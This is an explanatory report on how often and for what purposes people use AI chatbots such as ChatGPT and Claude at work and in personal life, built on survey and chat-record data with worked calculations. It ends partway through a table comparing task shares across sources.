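Daily use is less common at work. In August 2026, 16% of US employees used AI in their jobs every day, 32% used it at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page of employee survey results from the polling company Gallup. Two in five of the employees who used AI at work did so less than a few times a week.

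Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports Gallup's results for February, from 23,717 employees, and Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports those for the second quarter.

| Gallup survey | Daily | A few times a week or more | A few times a year or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 13% | 28% | 50% |
| Second quarter 2026 | 15% | 30% | 52% |
| August 2026 | 16% | 32% | 53% |

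All of the net growth in AI use was in frequent use. The share of employees who use AI only occasionally (the last column minus the one before it) fell from 22% in February to 21% in August. These changes are small, and rounding alone could shift them by a point.

Daily use also varies widely by industry. Gallup found that 44% of employees in technology were daily users, compared with 29% in finance and 24% in professional services. In the other seven industries, the share ranged from 8% to 17%.

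Workers in the euro area who use AI do so about three days a week on average, according to a European Central Bank survey reported in Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026).

### Hours of use at work

The Real-Time Population Survey is the main source on hours of use. Workers who used generative AI for their job in the previous week report whether they used it on one workday, more than one, or every workday. According to Bick, Blandin and Deming's notes to the data, they also report how long they actively used it on those days: less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours.

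These answers are imprecise. Someone with a five-day week who answers "more than one" day and "1 to 4 hours" may have used AI for as little as two hours or as much as sixteen. The same economists therefore give a wide range in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026), estimating that workers were using AI in between 1% and 7% of all work hours in late 2024.

The survey's published series gives a single estimate for each quarter. It rose from 4.1% of all work hours in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Over roughly the same period, the share of workers who had used generative AI for their job in the previous week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. Dividing hours by users gives the share of a weekly user's working time that involves AI:

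4.1 ÷ 28.2 ≈ 15%

6.3 ÷ 39.2 ≈ 16%

In a 40-hour week, both come to about six hours. The calculation assumes that people who use AI work about as many hours as people who don't. Most of the growth in hours came from more people using AI. The number of weekly users grew by 39%, while the hours per user grew by about 11%, a small increase compared with the uncertainty in the answers. These figures give little support to the FRED Blog's conclusion that existing users are "leaning on it more heavily".

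Six hours is an average, and many users spend much less. According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), 32% of workers in the 2024 surveys who had used generative AI in the past month spent an hour or more on it on the workdays they used it, 47% spent 15 to 59 minutes, and the rest spent less. People who used it on more days also used it for longer each day. Of those who used it every workday, 52% spent at least an hour a day on it, compared with 7% of those who had used it in the past month but not the past week. These percentages are approximate because the researchers later changed the order of the questions and revised the 2024 results.

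### Time saved

The survey's estimate of time saved comes from one question. The researchers remind each worker who used generative AI in the previous week how many hours they worked, then ask them to imagine that week without it and say "how many additional hours of work would you have needed" to get the same work done. The answers range from less than one hour to more than four. The researchers count workers who did not use AI that week as having saved no time.

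By this measure, generative AI saved 1.4% of all work hours in the last quarter of 2024, 2.0% a year later and 2.2% in each of the first two quarters of 2026, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026). Averaged over all workers, 2.2% is about 52 minutes of a 40-hour week. Averaged over only the 39.2% who had used AI in the previous week, the time saved is 5.5% of their hours, or about 2.2 hours each.

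The time saved per user has hardly changed since November 2024, when the St. Louis Fed put it at 5.4%. This is surprising, because the models have improved a great deal. Perhaps the people who took up AI later had less use for it, which would offset larger savings among the early users. The survey may also miss some of the change because its top answer is "four hours or more". A fifth of users were already in that category in 2024, and they would give the same answer if their savings doubled.

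The figure is also rough for several other reasons. Few people have done the same week's work both with and without AI, so most have to guess how long it would have taken without it, and someone who enjoys using a chatbot may guess high. Some of the work would also never have been done without AI. A café owner who has ChatGPT write six versions of a job advert might truthfully say that six adverts would have taken two more hours without it, but the owner would then have written only one. The question also doesn't count time lost by other people, such as a colleague who has to read a long, unedited report.

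Dividing the hours saved by the hours of use (2.2 ÷ 6.3) gives about 20 minutes saved for each hour spent with AI. The St. Louis Fed got a similar result from the 2024 data and notes that it is in line with the average gain in several randomised experiments. This agreement makes the answers plausible on average, though the hours of use are uncertain.

Even an accurate estimate of time saved would not show how much more work gets done. The St. Louis Fed points out that employees who finish early without their employer knowing may take the time as a break, in which case output stays the same.

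European workers report saving a median of three hours a week, according to Cyprus Mail, compared with two hours for American users in November 2024. The surveys are more than a year apart and may have worded the question differently, so this isn't good evidence that Europeans gain more. About a third of workers who use AI say that it cuts one to two hours from a given assignment, according to US Census Bureau data reported in CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* This result is even harder to compare with the others because an assignment could take anywhere from a morning to a month.

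### Messages per user

Chat records measure use in messages. Chatterji and colleagues report that in July 2025 about 700 million people a week used ChatGPT and sent it 18 billion messages:

18 billion ÷ 700 million ≈ 26 messages per user per week

This is a little under four messages a day per user. Each request counts as one message, so someone who asks for a recipe and then follows up with "what if I have no eggs?" has sent two. The true figure per person is probably a bit higher, because someone with two accounts counts as two users, as does someone who uses ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop without logging in.

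The typical user sends fewer messages than the average of 26 a week if a few people send a great many. Suppose that 10 users out of 100 send 170 messages a week each and the other 90 send 10 each. The average is 26, although nine in ten users send only 10. These numbers are invented, but Pew's survey suggests a split of this kind, since about a third of chatbot users use one several times a day or more and about another third use one less than several times a week. Age also contributes to the split. Chatterji and colleagues found that users under age 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults.

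CTV News reported that OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 and announced at the end of July that it had passed 1 billion active users across all its products. ChatGPT alone had about 1.2 billion weekly users by early December, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026).

OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer message total. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, gives shares of messages by topic and ranks countries by messages per person. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape*, a trade publication article, still uses the July 2025 figure of 2.5 billion messages a day. Dividing that total by the new number of users would give about 15 messages per user a week and make it look as if people had cut back, but the two numbers are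 from different years.

Figures on hours of use are harder to find for personal use than for work, but ChatGPT's records show that personal use was growing faster. Between June 2024 and June 2025, daily messages related to work a little more than tripled, while all other messages grew eightfold. These figures cover only consumer plans, so they exclude growth in accounts that employers pay for.

### How many people pay

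More than nine in ten ChatGPT users pay nothing. OpenAI had more than 100 million paying subscribers in December 2026, or roughly one in twelve weekly users by Faisal's calculation.

The number of subscribers has grown by about 70% since February, rather than doubling. The February figure of 50 million covered only individuals, while the new one includes business subscriptions. According to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI also had more than 9 million paying business users in February, which brings that month's total to about 59 million. Subscribers rose from about 6.6% to 8.3% of weekly users.

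### How use changes with experience

People who keep using ChatGPT tend to use it more over time. Chatterji and colleagues grouped users by sign-up date and found that messages per active user had grown in every group, with the earliest users sending the most. They attribute the growth to better models and to users gradually finding new uses for them. But people who quit are no longer counted as active users, so part of the rise could come from light users leaving.

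OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) follows a sample of accounts opened from mid-October 2025 onward. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than in their first four weeks and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The task count is weaker evidence of growing use than the message count because it includes every kind of task a user has ever tried, so it cannot fall even if the user tries a new feature once and never returns to it.

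In a consumer survey reported by PYMNTS, people new to generative AI used it for an average of 6.6 kinds of task, and those with at least a year's experience used it for 11.

The difference is much smaller at work. Equitable Growth reports that among workers who use generative AI for at least one task, those who already used it six months earlier use it for 0.4 more tasks than those who didn't. The average worker does 4.7 of the tasks on the survey's list. The comparison adjusts for occupation, age, sex and how many tasks each worker does, but early users may use AI for more tasks because they are keener on it.

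The researchers tried to separate the effect of learning from that of enthusiasm by looking at what people's jobs involve. Workers whose jobs involve tasks that many other people use AI for were also more likely to use it at home, even compared with others in the same broad occupation. What someone's job involves doesn't usually depend on their enthusiasm for chatbots, so this suggests that people learn to use AI at work and then apply it elsewhere. The comparison would be misleading if enthusiasts tended to move into jobs, or take on tasks, that suit AI.

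### Weekdays, weekends and time of day

Chatbot use is more personal at weekends. In its Economic Index report of June 2026, Anthropic found that personal use made up about 35% of conversations with Claude on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. The share of conversations about emotional support, medical questions and investment advice rose at weekends, while the share about business letters, marketing copy and slides fell.

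Anthropic gives only the shares, so the higher personal share at weekends could come from more personal use of Claude, less work use, or both. For example, if 35 out of 100 weekday conversations are personal, the personal share would rise to 49% if those stayed at 35 and the other 65 fell to 36.

Some work continues at weekends, when conversations about starting a business are most common and requests for help with job applications are less common. The work people bring to Claude at night and at weekends is also more typical of highly paid occupations, such as marketing management and programming.

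Requests also change over the day. People ask for news at around 7 a.m. and for help with business correspondence mostly during working hours, with a slight peak at 10 or 11. Recipe requests peak at 6 p.m., when their share of conversations is 2.3 times the average, and requests for films and other entertainment are most common later in the evening. Questions about sleep peak at around 5 a.m., presumably in part because people who sleep well are rarely awake to use Claude then. Requests vary over the year too. For example, tax questions surge just before the US filing deadline in April.

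## What do people use them for outside work?

Chatterji and colleagues estimated that 73% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans were unrelated to work in June 2025, up from 53% a year earlier. Six of the seven researchers had posts at OpenAI, so this is largely a company's account of its own product, but their paper describes the method in enough detail for readers to judge it.

### How the ChatGPT study sorted private chats

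The researchers randomly sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. Software removed names and other identifying details. A language model then assigned each message a label from a fixed list, and the researchers saw only the labels. The model used up to ten earlier messages as context, because a request such as "10 more" is unclear by itself.

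The model classified a message as work if it seemed likely to be part of someone's job. Its instructions gave rewriting a complaint to HR as an example of work, and asking whether ice reduces pimples as an example of non-work. A student's essay counts as non-work because homework isn't employment.

The sample covers only adults who were logged in to the Free, Plus or Pro plan. It leaves out accounts that employers and universities pay for, people who gave their age as under 18, people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their chats, deleted conversations, and banned or deactivated accounts. Excluding employers' accounts makes work use look rarer than it is, while excluding teenagers leaves out a lot of homework. People are probably also more likely to delete chats about private subjects, such as an illness or an affair, so the study may undercount those subjects.

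To check the labels, the researchers compared them with human judgements of conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats whose users had agreed to share them. According to a review of the paper's appendix, Chatterji and colleagues used only 149 conversations, and the human raters often disagreed with each other. Their agreement on topics was 0.46 on the kappa scale, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. If two raters would match one time in ten by chance, a kappa of 0.46 means they matched about half the time:

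0.10 + 0.46 × (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.51

When people can't agree on the right label, there is no clear standard for judging the software. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in large categories, but they distort small ones more. If 2% of messages belonged to a category and the software wrongly added 1 in 100 of the others, the study would report about 3%. The check is probably weakest for intimate subjects, since people who know their chats will be public are unlikely to discuss a failing marriage.

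### What people ask ChatGPT for

Three topics made up nearly 80% of conversations. By mid-2025, practical guidance accounted for 29%, and writing and seeking information for about 24% each. A request counts as guidance rather than information if the answer should vary from person to person. In an example from Chatterji and colleagues, the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon are information, while a training plan suited to one runner's fitness is guidance.

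Tutoring or teaching made up 10.2% of all messages, and general how-to advice 8.5%. In about two-thirds of writing requests, people wanted ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarise a text they already had. Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection, and 0.4% were for games or role play.

The researchers also sorted messages by what the person wanted. Over the whole period, people asked for information or advice in 49% of messages. In 40%, they wanted ChatGPT to do something, such as draft an email. In the remaining 11%, they expressed a view or feeling without wanting either. By the end of June 2025, asking had risen to 51.6% and expressing to 13.8%, while doing had fallen to 34.6%.

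Doing is more common at work, so the overall averages understate how much of personal use is asking. About a third of the sampled messages were for work, and 56% of those were doing. Taking out the work messages leaves roughly 56% asking, 32% doing and 12% expressing. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that asking was still the largest category outside work a year later.

Messages from the youngest and oldest adults are the most likely to be personal. About 77% of messages from people under 26 were unrelated to work, as were 84% of those from people aged 66 and over.

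### Why the personal share rose

Most of the rise in personal use came from existing ChatGPT users changing their habits, rather than from newcomers with more personal requests. Changes within groups of users who signed up at the same time account for more than two-thirds of the growth in non-work use. Among people who had joined by mid-2024, the non-work share rose almost in step with the share among all users.

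The most likely reason is that people find new uses over time. Someone who signs up to fix a cover letter may later ask about a recipe, a rash or a child's fractions homework. New features also helped. Image requests surged after ChatGPT's image generator improved in spring 2025.

Some work may also have moved out of the sample as employers bought their own accounts and programmers took up separate coding tools. Technical help fell from 12% of messages to about 5% in a year, and the researchers think those tools may be the reason. But even if all of those requests were for work, keeping them at 12% would have lowered the non-work share in June 2025 only from 73% to about 68%. Lost programming requests therefore explain at most about a quarter of the 20-point rise in that share.

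### What has changed since 2025

OpenAI now publishes regular updates that use the study's original sorting instructions. The October 2026 release covers a million messages a month. The table gives some of its results, as reported in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) and *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026).

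| Share of consumer ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Not related to work | 48.4% | 67.8% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |

Seeking information is now about level with writing, at one in five messages, according to Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*.

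OpenAI has enlarged the sample and restated earlier months, and the new series starts several points below the old one. The gap between the study's 73% and the newer 67.8% therefore doesn't mean that personal use has fallen. Comparisons within one series are safer, and both series show a large rise.

In the study's data, writing fell from 36% of ChatGPT messages to 24% in the year to July 2025, but total messages grew more than fivefold, so the number of writing requests more than tripled. Work's share of messages also fell. Rijo describes this as people using ChatGPT less for work, but a smaller share doesn't mean that they do.

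Images are the clearest new use. OpenAI reports that their share of messages grew after it released a new image model in April 2026, and that images and other media make up more than one in ten messages in Brazil and Colombia.

### Personal use of Claude

A smaller share of Claude use is personal. Anthropic put it at 35% of conversations in November 2025 and 42% in February 2026. Each figure comes from a single week, so the season or news events may explain part of the increase. Anthropic began sampling every day for its June 2026 report. The weekday and weekend figures in that report average about 39%, assuming equal use each day, so they don't suggest a further rise.

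Part of the gap between Claude and ChatGPT exists because Anthropic counts coursework separately from personal use, while OpenAI includes it in non-work use. Claude's users also have unusually high incomes, and many of them are programmers.

Anthropic sorts conversations by what they produce. A quarter of personal conversations produce an explanation, 22% a recommendation and 6% a document. Documents are the most common result of work conversations, at 20%. More than 80% of the conversations that produce recipes, guidance or creative writing are personal. The creative writing is mostly fan fiction, invented worlds and poetry, and personal plans are often travel itineraries or workout schedules.

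### Why surveys and chat records differ

Some uses appear much more common in surveys than in chat records. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 42% of adults said they used chatbots to search for information, 25% for fun or entertainment, 24% to make or edit images or videos, and 20% to seek medical advice, according to ABC News. These are shares of all adults, not of chatbot users as ABC describes them. One in ten adults used chatbots for emotional support.

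The table sets these answers beside the nearest categories in ChatGPT's records. The matches are loose, and the message shares cover users worldwide.

| Use | US adults who report it | Nearest category of ChatGPT messages |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 42% | Seeking information, about 20% |
| Fun or entertainment | 25% | Games and role play, 0.4% |
| Making or editing images or videos | 24% | Images and other media, 8.8% |
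| Medical advice | 20% | Health, fitness, beauty and self-care, under 10% |
| Emotional support | About 10% | Relationships and personal reflection, 1.9% |

The survey and message percentages measure different things. A survey counts people who use a chatbot for a given purpose, however rarely. That purpose's share of messages also depends on how often those people use the chatbot for it and how much they use it for everything else.

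Emotional support is a good example. One in ten adults is about a fifth of chatbot users, and in mid-2025 the average ChatGPT user sent about 26 messages a week. If 1.9% of those messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and a fifth of users sent all of them, each would send about two and a half a week:

(0.019 × 26) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 2.5

A person could send that many messages in one bad evening, so the two figures are compatible. Although the share is small, 1.9% of 18 billion messages a week is about 340 million.

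Labels widen the gap further. Someone who asks for help with a text message to an estranged brother may want comfort, but the software would probably classify the request as writing. Likewise, "fun" could include a poem, a picture or an argument about football, few of which would count as games.

A small group can also send many messages. Tutoring makes up about a tenth of ChatGPT messages, and only about 12% of respondents to the Census household survey reported that anyone at home had used AI for schoolwork. Those shares are nearly equal, whereas for emotional support the share of people is about five times the share of messages. A student working through a problem set may ask a question at every step.

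Lists of popular uses can be misleading if they rely on what people write about online. Zao-Sanders (2025) ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI after collecting examples from Reddit, Quora and online articles. Chatterji and colleagues think those sources are unrepresentative. They probably are, since people rarely post about asking a chatbot to shorten an email.

### Health

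About a third of American adults use chatbots for health, according to a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 adults (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). The survey asked chatbot users about eight reasons for doing so, and 34% of all adults gave at least one. Nearly all of those people gave several.

| Reason | Share of all US adults |
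|---|---|
| To get health information quickly | 28% |
| To work out what is causing symptoms | 25% |
| Because it is cheap or free | 22% |
| To get information they are uncomfortable talking about | 18% |
| To help decide whether to see a doctor | 15% |

Between 20% and 25% of adults also use chatbots to understand lab results, a doctor's diagnosis or a treatment. Among chatbot users, the shares are about twice as high. Half have tried to find the cause of symptoms this way, and 39% have asked about lab results, according to the survey's question-by-question results (Pew Research Center, 2026).

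Like chatbot users in general, people who use chatbots for health are more likely than other adults to be under 50, Asian American, university graduates or in the upper income tier. Using chatbots for health is also more common among adults who are more excited than concerned about the spread of AI (60%) than among those who are more concerned than excited (21%).

Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47% of people who use chatbots this way consider the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% not helpful. This is weak evidence that the information is correct, because few people can check a diagnosis themselves, a confident wrong answer may still feel helpful, and people who stopped after a bad experience are no longer in the group.

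Users are more divided about privacy. 29% are extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, 42% are somewhere in between, and 26% are not too or not at all comfortable.

Most of this use is occasional. In a Pew survey from October 2025, 7% of adults got health information from chatbots often or extremely often, and 59% never did, according to EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice*. The remaining adults, roughly a third, did so sometimes or rarely. This suggests that about 41% used chatbots for health at least rarely, more than the 34% in June 2026. Health use probably didn't fall, since the earlier survey asked how often people got health information from a range of sources, while the later one asked about specific reasons.

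### News and emotional support

Few people rely on chatbots for news. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of adults in an August 2026 Pew survey got news from them at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier and close to the 13% in Pew's February survey. Another 20% did so rarely. Only 1% prefer chatbots to other ways of getting news. Of those who ever use them for news, 57% say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

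Young adults are more likely than older ones to use chatbots for emotional support, but they are pessimistic about it. In the June survey, 49% of adults under 30 thought chatbots mostly hurt people who use them for loneliness, and 23% thought they mostly help. Among all adults, the figures were 39% and 19%. Opinion was more evenly split on stress, with 29% saying chatbots mostly hurt and 22% saying they mostly help. These are opinions about other people's use, and the survey didn't measure whether anyone became more or less lonely.

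People who do talk to ChatGPT about themselves seem to like the answers. Chatterji and colleagues used software to look for signs of satisfaction in each user's next message. Conversations in the category that includes chitchat, relationships and role play had more than seven good responses for every bad one, compared with 1.7 for images and other media. But human raters barely agreed on what counted as a good response (kappa of 0.13), so the exact ratios mean little.

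### What chatbots replace

Chatterji and colleagues call information requests to ChatGPT a very close substitute for web search. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a bus company's phone number would otherwise have used a search engine. But the researchers couldn't see whether ChatGPT users searched the web less, and some may use one to check the other. Practical guidance is a weaker substitute for search, because a web page can't adjust a workout plan when a reader mentions a bad knee.

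Doctors are still a far more common source of health information than AI. In a February 2026 poll by the health policy organisation KFF, about eight in ten adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year and about three in ten from AI, according to The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026). In a larger West Health and Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025, more than half of those who use AI for health said they do so before or after seeing a doctor, HealthDay (2026) reports.

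A minority of people do seem to use chatbots instead of seeing a doctor. Among people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 27% said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they couldn't afford one. Since only one in four adults used AI for health, these groups are at most about 7% and 3.5% of adults. Some of them would have gone without advice if they had not used a chatbot, so the share who used one in place of a visit is probably lower. Chatbots may also lead some people to see a doctor, since 15% of adults use them to help decide whether to go.

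In the Census Bureau's household survey of June 2025, 4.5% of respondents reported that AI had been used instead of hiring someone, which is about one in thirteen of those who reported any AI use in the household. The answers don't show whether that person would have been a tutor, a translator, a lawyer, a tax preparer or someone else. They also rely on people's guesses about what they would have done without AI. Someone who has a chatbot design a birthday invitation may report that it replaced a designer, even if they would never have hired one.

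There is less evidence on whether chatbots replace friends and family. The 18% of adults who use chatbots for health questions they are uncomfortable talking about might otherwise have asked nobody. People would probably have gone without many of the small things they request, such as a bedtime story about a particular child's hamster.

### What people would pay

Most people pay nothing for chatbots, so spending is a poor guide to what personal use is worth to them. Economists instead estimate consumer surplus, the difference between the most people would pay for something and what they do pay. Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), whose work Chatterji and colleagues cite, estimate that generative AI produced at least $97 billion in consumer surplus in the United States in 2024.

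They used choice experiments, which estimate how much people value something from the choices they make between options. In a common design, researchers offer people varying sums of money to give up a service for a month. If half of those offered $50 accept, the typical user values a month of the service at about $50.

$97 billion a year is an average of about $365 for each of the roughly 265 million American adults. If four in ten adults used generative AI in 2024, it was worth an average of a little over $900 a year per user, or about $76 a month. A few people who value it very highly could account for much of the total.

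The estimate covers generative AI as a whole, so it doesn't isolate personal use. It also predates much of the growth in use since 2024. People can choose differently in an experiment than they would with their own money, especially if they have never had to think about the price.

The value of a chatbot also depends on what people would use instead. Someone who uses one only to look up facts should accept a small sum to give it up, because a free search engine would do nearly as well. People are likely to want more money if the alternative is an expensive professional, or if they have nobody to ask.

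## What do employees use them for?

American workers mostly use AI to look things up and to write. In March 2026 the U.S. Census Bureau asked workers whether they had used AI on the job for any of 11 tasks, and it published the results in August. The most common task was searching for information or technical help (37%), followed by writing communications, documentation or instructions (32%), generating ideas (32%), interpreting, translating or summarising information (31%), and administrative tasks (27%). Coding, customer support and managing supply chains were less common.

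The Census figures are percentages of all workers, including the 45% who had not used AI for any of the tasks. A similar Gallup list for the second quarter of 2026, reported by Kemp, gives percentages of only those employees who use AI. Dividing the Census figures by 0.55, the share of workers who had used AI for at least one task, puts both lists on the same basis. A dash means the survey has no published figure for that use.

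| Use | All workers (Census) | Workers who use AI (Census) | Employees who use AI (Gallup) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 37% | 67% | 49% |
| Writing | 32% | 58% | 51% |
| Generating ideas | 32% | 58% | – |
| Interpreting, translating or summarising | 31% | 56% | – |
| Administrative tasks | 27% | 49% | – |
| General assistance or problem-solving | – | – | 39% |

The surveys agree on the top two uses but not on their order. Their figures for searching may differ because the Bureau's category includes technical help and its definition of AI covers older technology such as voice recognition. The five Census percentages add up to 159, so workers who use AI had used it for an average of nearly three of these five tasks.

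Specialised uses are much less common. Among Gallup's AI users, 18% use it for data science or analytics, 17% for making slides, and 16% each for coding and for automating processes. Coding is more common among people who use AI at least a few times a week (22%) than among those who use it less often (8%). Gallup found the same pattern in 2025 when it asked about coding assistants.

Workers' uses of AI also vary with education. In the Census survey, 46% of workers with a bachelor's degree had used AI to interpret, translate or summarise information, compared with 25% of those with some college or a two-year degree and 16% of those with a high school diploma or less. Men were more likely than women to have used AI for searching (42% to 31%) and summarising (34% to 28%). Age mattered less. Among workers under 50, 34% had used AI for writing, compared with 29% of older workers, and the Bureau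 found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in searching.

Coding is a less common use of AI than writing or searching, but people who use AI for coding are more likely to say it has improved their productivity. In Gallup's survey, 77% of them say so, compared with 68% of those who use it for writing and 65% of those who use it for searching. But they are rating AI as a whole, and people who use it for coding tend to use it more often. The share reporting a gain also rises with the number of uses, from 45% among people with one or two to 90% among those with seven or more. Kemp points out that people who find AI valuable may look for more to do with it, so this doesn't prove that adding uses makes people more productive.

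Frequent users say they now spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in collaboration or mental effort (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*).

### Work messages in ChatGPT's records

Writing is also the most common work use in ChatGPT's records. Chatterji and colleagues classified about 40% of work messages in July 2025 as writing and 24% as practical guidance. Technical help, which includes programming, fell from 18% to just over 10% over the previous year.

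Across work and personal use combined, most writing requests were for changes to the user's own text. An employee might paste in a draft email to a supplier and ask for a politer version. At work, people also tended to want the text itself, not just advice about it. Nearly 35% of all work messages were requests for ChatGPT to write or change something.

Since the study covers only personal accounts, it may not reflect how staff use a company account, especially one connected to company files.

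### The tasks in each person's job

A list of 11 tasks is too short to show how a financial adviser's use of AI differs from a nurse's. O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Labor Department, lists about 2,000 detailed tasks, but nobody would complete a questionnaire that long. Bick, Blandin, Deming and Schumacher worked around this problem in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, an Equitable Growth working paper that uses the Real-Time Population Survey.

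Each worker types in a job title, and software matches it to an occupation. The researchers show the worker the ten tasks that O\*NET rates as most important for that occupation and ask which ones the worker does. They ask people who use generative AI for their job, "For which of these activities do you regularly use Generative AI?" An economics professor's list, for example, includes "Research topics in area of expertise". The professor would tick it once if it is part of the job, and again if they regularly use AI for it.

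Nearly 14,000 workers took part in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. An occupation's adoption rate is the share of its workers who use generative AI for their job at all. A task's adoption rate is the share of people performing it who regularly use AI for it, so a task that few people do can still have a high rate.

Six of the ten occupations with the highest rates are in computing, led by computer and information research scientists (87.3%) and information security analysts (85.4%). The other four are public relations specialists (80.4%), personal financial advisers (79.7%), chief executives (79.7%), and market research analysts and marketing specialists (78.7%). Rates are lowest in hands-on and face-to-face work.

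The tasks with the highest rates of AI use involve a lot of reading, writing and analysis. Among people who read documents to gather technical information, 61.3% regularly use AI to do it. The rate is 60.7% for preparing research reports, 57.5% for analysing data to identify trends, and 55% for developing marketing plans.

Bick and colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use generative AI, but in only about one in six do more than 70% use it. These shares give more weight to occupations with more workers. Usage rates for individual tasks are lower. About 43% of tasks have rates above 20%, fewer than 3% have rates above 50%, and none has a rate above 70%.

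The share of workers who use AI can be much higher for an occupation than for any of its tasks, because different workers use AI for different parts of the job. If eight out of ten programmers use AI, each for half of their tasks, the occupation's rate is 80%, but the average rate for its tasks is 40%. The word "regularly" in the question about tasks probably lowers the task rates further.

Workers in the same occupation also differ widely in whether they use AI, and occupation explains less than a fifth of the variation. Once the task is known, age, sex, race and education do little to improve predictions of AI use. The researchers think experience with AI explains some of the remaining differences.

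The researchers treat their estimates as a lower bound because the survey misses embedded AI that workers don't notice and AI use in tasks outside the top ten.

### Why exposure scores predict only part of this

Before surveys like this existed, researchers usually relied on exposure scores to estimate which jobs AI would affect. Bick and colleagues tested several of these scores against their survey's adoption rates and report that the scores explain between 5% and 53% of the variation between occupations. A score would explain 100% if it predicted every occupation's rate perfectly, and 0% if it did no better than using the average rate for every occupation.

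The best score, by Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), compares the abilities a job requires with those that AI systems have demonstrated. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) estimated which tasks a language model could help people do at least twice as productively, and made three versions of their score. The version that assumes the least capable AI explains 4.5% of the variation, and the version that assumes the most capable explains 50%. A 2018 score, made for an earlier kind of machine learning, explains 0.6%, which is below the range the researchers quote.

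Bick and colleagues use a simple model to show why even a good score leaves so much unexplained. In the model, a worker uses AI for a task if:

gain in productivity > barrier for the task + barrier for the worker + other personal barriers

A score estimates only the gain from using a chatbot, not the barriers to using it. Some barriers affect everyone who does a task, such as an employer's ban on putting the confidential data it involves into a chatbot. Others depend on the worker, such as weak computer skills or having no reason to work faster. The estimated gain may also be wrong. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) found that the Eloundou method gives notably different scores when researchers apply it with newer models.

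The problem is clearest in clerical work. The researchers made the predictions in this table by fitting a straight line to occupations' adoption rates and their most generous Eloundou scores, so each prediction is the typical rate for an occupation with that score.

| Occupation | Predicted rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61.0% | 16.8% |
| Customer service representatives | 61.0% | 30.1% |
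| Data entry keyers | 56.1% | 26.7% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54.0% | 7.6% |
| Bank tellers | 51.8% | 18.1% |
| Special education teachers | 38.6% | 70.9% |
| Computer and office machine repairers | 36.0% | 75.7% |

Medical secretaries score so high because much of their work is text, but that text is about patients, and privacy rules may keep it out of a chatbot. The researchers also suggest that standardised procedures leave clerical workers little room to experiment, while people in jobs where use was higher than predicted tend to have more control over how they work. These explanations are plausible, but the survey didn't test them.

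According to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), a task's score may make it look suitable for AI even though the task depends on physical access, a live conversation, exact results or someone taking responsibility for the outcome. A receptionist's job involves several of these.

Another possible reason is that employers can use AI for clerical work without the clerks using it. If a bank's chatbot answers customers directly, the bank uses AI for customer service but its representatives may not. An exposure score could then be right about what AI can do even if the survey found few users.

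Some of the largest gaps may be partly due to chance. The researchers include any occupation with at least 20 respondents, and a rate based on 20 people has a margin of error of around 20 percentage points. Among hundreds of occupations, a few will have measured rates far from their true ones, and a list of the biggest gaps is likely to include them. This may partly explain why construction equipment operators appear to use AI so much, at 60.7% against a prediction of 19.5%. The line also seems to predict at most 61%, so it underestimates computing jobs in which more than 80% of workers use AI.

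Exposure scores predict adoption only moderately well even without these cases. Lindenlaub and colleagues (2026) found the same in a 2024 survey of German workers.

### Why chat records and surveys disagree

Chat records and surveys give very different answers about which tasks people do with AI. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with records from ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot across 332 types of task. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship, the survey's correlation with the records was 0.11 for ChatGPT, 0.34 for Claude and 0.10 for Copilot. The records don't agree much with each other either, with correlations of 0.38 for ChatGPT and Claude, the closest pair, and 0.08 for Claude and Copilot.

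Each source has a different task at the top:

| Task | Survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Workers whose occupation lists the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing documents | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
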